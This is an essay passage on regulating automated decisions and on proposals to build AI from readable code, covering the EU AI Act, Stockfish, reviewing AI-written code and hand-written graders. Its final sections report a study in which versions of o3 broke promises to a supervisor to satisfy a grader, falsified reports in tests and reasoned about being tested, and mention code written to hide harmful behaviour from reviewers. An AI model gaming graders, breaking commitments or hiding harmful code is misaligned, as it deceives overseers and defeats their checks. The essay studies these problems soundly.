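Holstege and colleagues list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit profiling like DUO's. That is doubtful under the guidelines, because staff wrote the whole formula and the computer only applied it.

The classification matters because the Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, which include many that decide on benefits, jobs, credit or policing. Developers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*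 (2026).

A benefits office therefore has a perverse incentive to replace a model like Smart Check with a formula like DUO's, because doing so would let it avoid these duties. A documented assessment of who the profile would flag, and with what consequences, could have exposed DUO's problem years earlier.

The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Without it, the Act could cover every spreadsheet that calculates a pension, even though administrative law already governs official rules. But that law can be slow to protect people, as it was with Robodebt, which violated ordinary social security law from the start. It is too early to know whether offices will change methods to avoid the Act, because its main duties have not yet taken effect.

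### What other European law still requires

The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, whether the computer's rules are written or learned. Where such decisions are allowed, the people affected can usually demand human review. Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily exempt it from these restrictions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the result.

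People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin. An office that uses a hand-written rule must explain it too, but should find that easier.

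European equality law applies to any "provision, criterion or practice", so it covers both points tables and neural networks. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the institution must prove that it did not discriminate. Robodebt instead made individuals disprove the government's claim. But a claimant still needs initial evidence, and the students DUO investigated had no figures on whom the profile flagged.

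Replacing a model with rules could make such figures harder to get. The AI Act's exception for using sensitive data to check for bias applies to AI systems, so an office whose formula falls outside the Act can't rely on it. The office would need another legal basis or, as in the DUO audit, a statistics office willing to supply totals for each group.

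## Proposals to build advanced AI from readable code

Robodebt and the DUO profile each automated one narrow calculation. Some AI safety researchers propose something far more ambitious, which is to use readable code for work now done by large neural networks, the opaque learned models behind today's chatbots. People could never write that much code themselves, so the researchers want language models to write it and people to check it, much as CLIPPER has a language model write rules for tables of data.

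### Trusting a program without trusting its author

The AI researcher Joar Skalse points out that we can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because we can check the steps. We can't check a chess move this way unless we are good at chess ourselves. Much of what people want from AI is also hard to check without being good at the task.

The three usual ways to gain confidence in a neural network's answer are to check the answer, check the network, or rely on the training that produced it. Skalse adds a fourth, in which the network writes a readable program, people check the program, and the program produces the answers. For example, testers can try thousands of medical questions on a language model and still not rule out that some question would make it recommend homeopathy. If the model instead writes an expert system to give medical advice, a reviewer might be able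 to show that no input leads to that recommendation.

Critics replied that only a generally intelligent model could write a generally intelligent program, so developers would have to build the dangerous system first. Skalse accepts this because the aim is to end up with a system people can trust, even if developers must build an opaque one along the way. The opaque model would still have to write the code without hiding anything harmful that reviewers would miss. Skalse thinks this is easier than making the model safe to act by itself, since writing software is a limited task.

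### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, describe how such a program might grow. In ordinary training, each mistake leads to small changes throughout the network, and nobody can tell what any one change means. In their method, each change is a pull request, the software industry's term for a proposed edit that colleagues inspect before it becomes part of the program. The process would go roughly like this:

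1. Start with a small program in plain code.
2. Run it, in a simulation if mistakes would be dangerous, and look for something it does badly.
3. Have a language model propose an edit that adds the missing ability or corrects the fault.
4. Test the edited part by itself, and have language models review the code.
5. Have people audit the result, accept the edit and return to step 2.

The program would go into use only after this checking, and it would not learn afterwards. Reviewers could also remove unwanted abilities. For example, Voyager, an earlier system, plays the video game Minecraft by writing its own library of small functions. Segerie and Gédéon would delete a function such as "Combat humans" before letting a similar system run.

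Proponents expect reviewers to find a wrong goal more easily in code than in a neural network, because one part of the program could specify the system's goal. The version history would show when and why each line was added. They also prefer many specialised programs to one general one, because nobody could talk a household robot into attacking someone if its code only let it load the dishwasher.

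Segerie and Gédéon call the plan speculative and consider their case for its safety weaker than their case for its feasibility. They also set aside "deep deception", which could emerge from parts that each look harmless.

### The flower prototype

Their prototype recognises one category of photograph, mostly daisies. They divided a flower into a head, leaves and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. They then trained a small neural network to recognise each part and used even smaller ones to combine the results. On a test set in which half the photographs showed the flowers, this system was right 76 percent of the time and a single ordinary network 92 percent, so the system made three times as many mistakes.

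The comparison may even favour the prototype, because its leaf and stem networks had 960 adjustable numbers, or parameters, each, while the ordinary network had about 1,000 in total. But in a comment on *Constructability*, another version of the post, a reader asked whether the ordinary network had 1,000 neurons, not 1,000 parameters. If so, that network was much larger, because each neuron usually has many parameters, and the comparison doesn't favour the prototype.

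The prototype also used a separate neural network to recognise each part, rather than plain code. Language models were too unreliable at sorting the training images into petals, stems and so on, so Segerie and Gédéon sorted them by hand. Dividing the task still had advantages. They could see that the petal network worked on one photograph and the disk network didn't. They could also replace the petal network with another, trained on slightly different images, without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

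### What happened to the readable chess program

Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that readable code can become very capable is Stockfish, a free chess program. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. On that scale, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 780 points gives 0.99, so version 10 should beat version 1 almost every time.

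In those years, Stockfish scored each position with a formula built from chess concepts that experts had chosen. The developers tuned the formula by playing test games, so it wasn't purely a hand-written rule. In August 2020 they added a neural network that had learned from millions of examples to score positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo points.

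The lead later grew to about 250 rating points, at which the old formula would average 0.19 points per game. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, according to the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Segerie and Gédéon published their proposal eight months later, but the record they cite ends before the developers added the network. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by another neural network.

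Part of Stockfish is still ordinary code, which searches through possible moves and uses the network to score the positions they lead to. People can follow how the code searches, but not why the network scores one position higher than another. A reader of Skalse's proposal suggested making such hybrids more readable by having language models write a thousand small functions, each detecting one feature, such as a king with three pawns in front of it. The remaining network could then be smaller.

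In chess, readable code can outplay every human, but a learned model can do better still. Chess developers care mostly about strength, so they had little reason to keep the weaker version. Someone who cared more about safety might accept a loss of 250 points, but would have to persuade competitors to accept it too.

### Names that may not match the world

Code is readable largely because its parts have names, and names can mislead. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, gives the example of a small probability model. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model look easy to understand, but its calculations would be the same if random strings replaced them. Someone has to test whether a part labelled "tree" responds to trees, just as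 they would test a neuron in a network.

A benefits program could have the same fault. A variable called "lives alone" might record whether the city's register lists another adult at the address. The program runs the same way whatever the variable is called, and a reviewer who trusts the name won't notice the mismatch. Even in the flower prototype, the networks learned from isolated parts on a black background, and only some of them recognised those parts fairly well in whole photographs.

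Several readers thought Wentworth's conclusion was too strong. One argued that the difference is a matter of degree. A probability model that needs five unlabelled numbers for a task is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but nobody can understand either if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. Another reader added that a model with a fixed method of reasoning has fewer places where a dangerous calculation could go unnoticed.

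Others pointed out that engineers choose names to match the data they feed in, so a mismatch between the two is a coding error, which is easier to find and correct than a mismatch that arose during opaque training. Wentworth replied that large programs written by people also have this problem, but agreed that it is much worse in a computer-generated system of the same size.

These replies work well for short rules, because anyone can find out what "aged 18 to 20" refers to. They are less reassuring about constructability, because a language model would write the code and choose most of the names.

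### Code as large as the model it replaces

A readable program that matched a general AI system might be too large to read. One of Wentworth's critics, who agreed with this part of the argument, imagined a program that contained everything from the usual colour of tyres to hints about which inequality to try in a mathematical proof. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated than the small readable models researchers have built so far.

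Another reader objected that people can read and improve software such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's image renderer, even though it is too complex for any one person to understand. That is true, but these programs cover subjects that people already understood well enough to write down, and nobody has a comparable account of how to hold a conversation.

Segerie and Gédéon try to show that the amount of code would be manageable. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these would take about 100 million lines, roughly what they estimate for macOS. But the calculation leaves out how the concepts affect one another, and XCON became hard to maintain at about 6,200 rules because its rules interacted.

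Skalse answers that if no readable program can do a task, researchers will never fully explain a neural network that does it, because a full explanation would amount to such a program. Writing readable code should therefore be no harder than fully explaining networks, though both could fail. Skalse expects that developers would have to keep some opaque parts in practice.

### Cheap to write, expensive to review

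In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could write programs of this size. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervising Claude had converted Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code, spending about 120,000 dollars on AI, or roughly 15 cents a line. Both projects replaced programs that already worked, so the engineers could compare the new behaviour with the old. Engineers building a readable replacement for a chatbot would have no existing version in code to compare it with.

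Coding agents have also begun to write the kind of program that constructability requires. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a method in which an agent improves a readable program by editing it directly, using test results, logs and replays of earlier attempts. On 10 of 13 simulated fluid-flow control problems, compact programs written by agents did at least as well as the best neural networks.

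An agent can run a simulation as often as its budget allows. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent also reads the simulation's source code before writing a program to act in it. A city has no such code describing its claimants' lives, so these results may not apply to cities.

Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. If a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour, GitHub's 800,000 lines would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and 100 million lines would take about 300 years. *Does code quality still matter* (2026) points out that people who are responsible for AI-written code still have to review it and fix its bugs. According to *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, some developers expect that nobody will inspect source code in future. If they are right, building AI from readable code would lose its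 main advantage.

Reviewing is harder still if the code's author might be hiding something. A commenter on *Constructability* mentions the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write code that looks innocent but does something harmful. The harmful part can pass for an honest mistake, so reviewers would have to catch nearly every bug to be safe. Strict coding standards would help. One requires every loop to have a repetition limit that a tool can verify, and forbids functions that call themselves. Language models could also do much of the reviewing, but people would then be relying on opaque models to check that the code was safe.

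### Hand-written graders

A more modest option is to keep the neural network and write some of the parts around it by hand. Developers already do this in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the grader may run tests and check whether they pass.

Writing a good grader can be difficult. Researchers once spent two hours writing one to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the backflip was less elegant than one the robot learned from about 900 pieces of feedback from a person. Segerie and Gédéon note that language models have since improved on human work, with a system called Eureka writing short scoring functions that outperform those of human experts.

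But even a short, clear grader only measures a proxy for what its developers want. Suppose the invented city trains an AI agent to process claims. The grader gives one point for closing a claim within a week and takes away two if the claimant complains. Both criteria are sensible and easy to read. The agent could score well by quickly rejecting people who are unlikely to complain, and nobody would see that from the grader's code.

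A capable model may also learn a more general strategy: work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that does what its developers intend.

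To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

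| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports.

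The researchers also looked at harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less. Højmark and colleagues therefore think the models became more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the rise was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The beliefs were artificial and the versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't measure how often a released model would break a promise.

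Other models varied widely in how far they shifted their coding style towards the grader's preference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after training that taught it to exploit its tests. The same kind of training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 to 15 points.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest why reward-seeking might spread. A habit that suits one task earns a high score only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on all of them. In the model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward becomes dominant if the training is varied enough. If real training works this way, writing a separate grader for each of a thousand tasks could make reward-seeking more likely, however readable each grader is. Adding more tasks wouldn't remove reward-seeking as long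 as it scores the same as the intended behaviour.

### Written principles

Developers also write down in ordinary language how a model should behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, so outsiders can read it and object, an opportunity Eric Loomis did not have with the COMPAS formula. One response, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, discusses corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its creators change its preferences.

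But a written principle doesn't determine behaviour the way a formula does. DUO's computer gave every student with the same details the same score. When a neural network applies a principle, it interprets the words case by case, and nobody can read that interpretation in the network's parameters. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to add error handling to a function, which could mean catching errors, checking the inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log. A model might choose differently each time.

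"Treat claimants fairly" leaves even more room for interpretation. It could mean that the false positive rate is the same in each group, or that flags are right equally often in each group, and these goals can conflict. The city's staff could read the principle, but they would have to count the model's decisions by group to find out which kind of fairness, if any, resulted.

A model can also represent a principle correctly and still act against it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late version of o3 restated from its training documents that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task got done. It then considered how the grader would score the attempt. After concluding that an honest admission of failure would not pass the tests, it made the commitment and broke it.

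In that case, the written reasoning revealed the conflict. Good behaviour can be harder to interpret. In other transcripts, models recognised they were being tested and sided with users, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that choice. Someone who saw only the result would conclude that the model had followed the principle.
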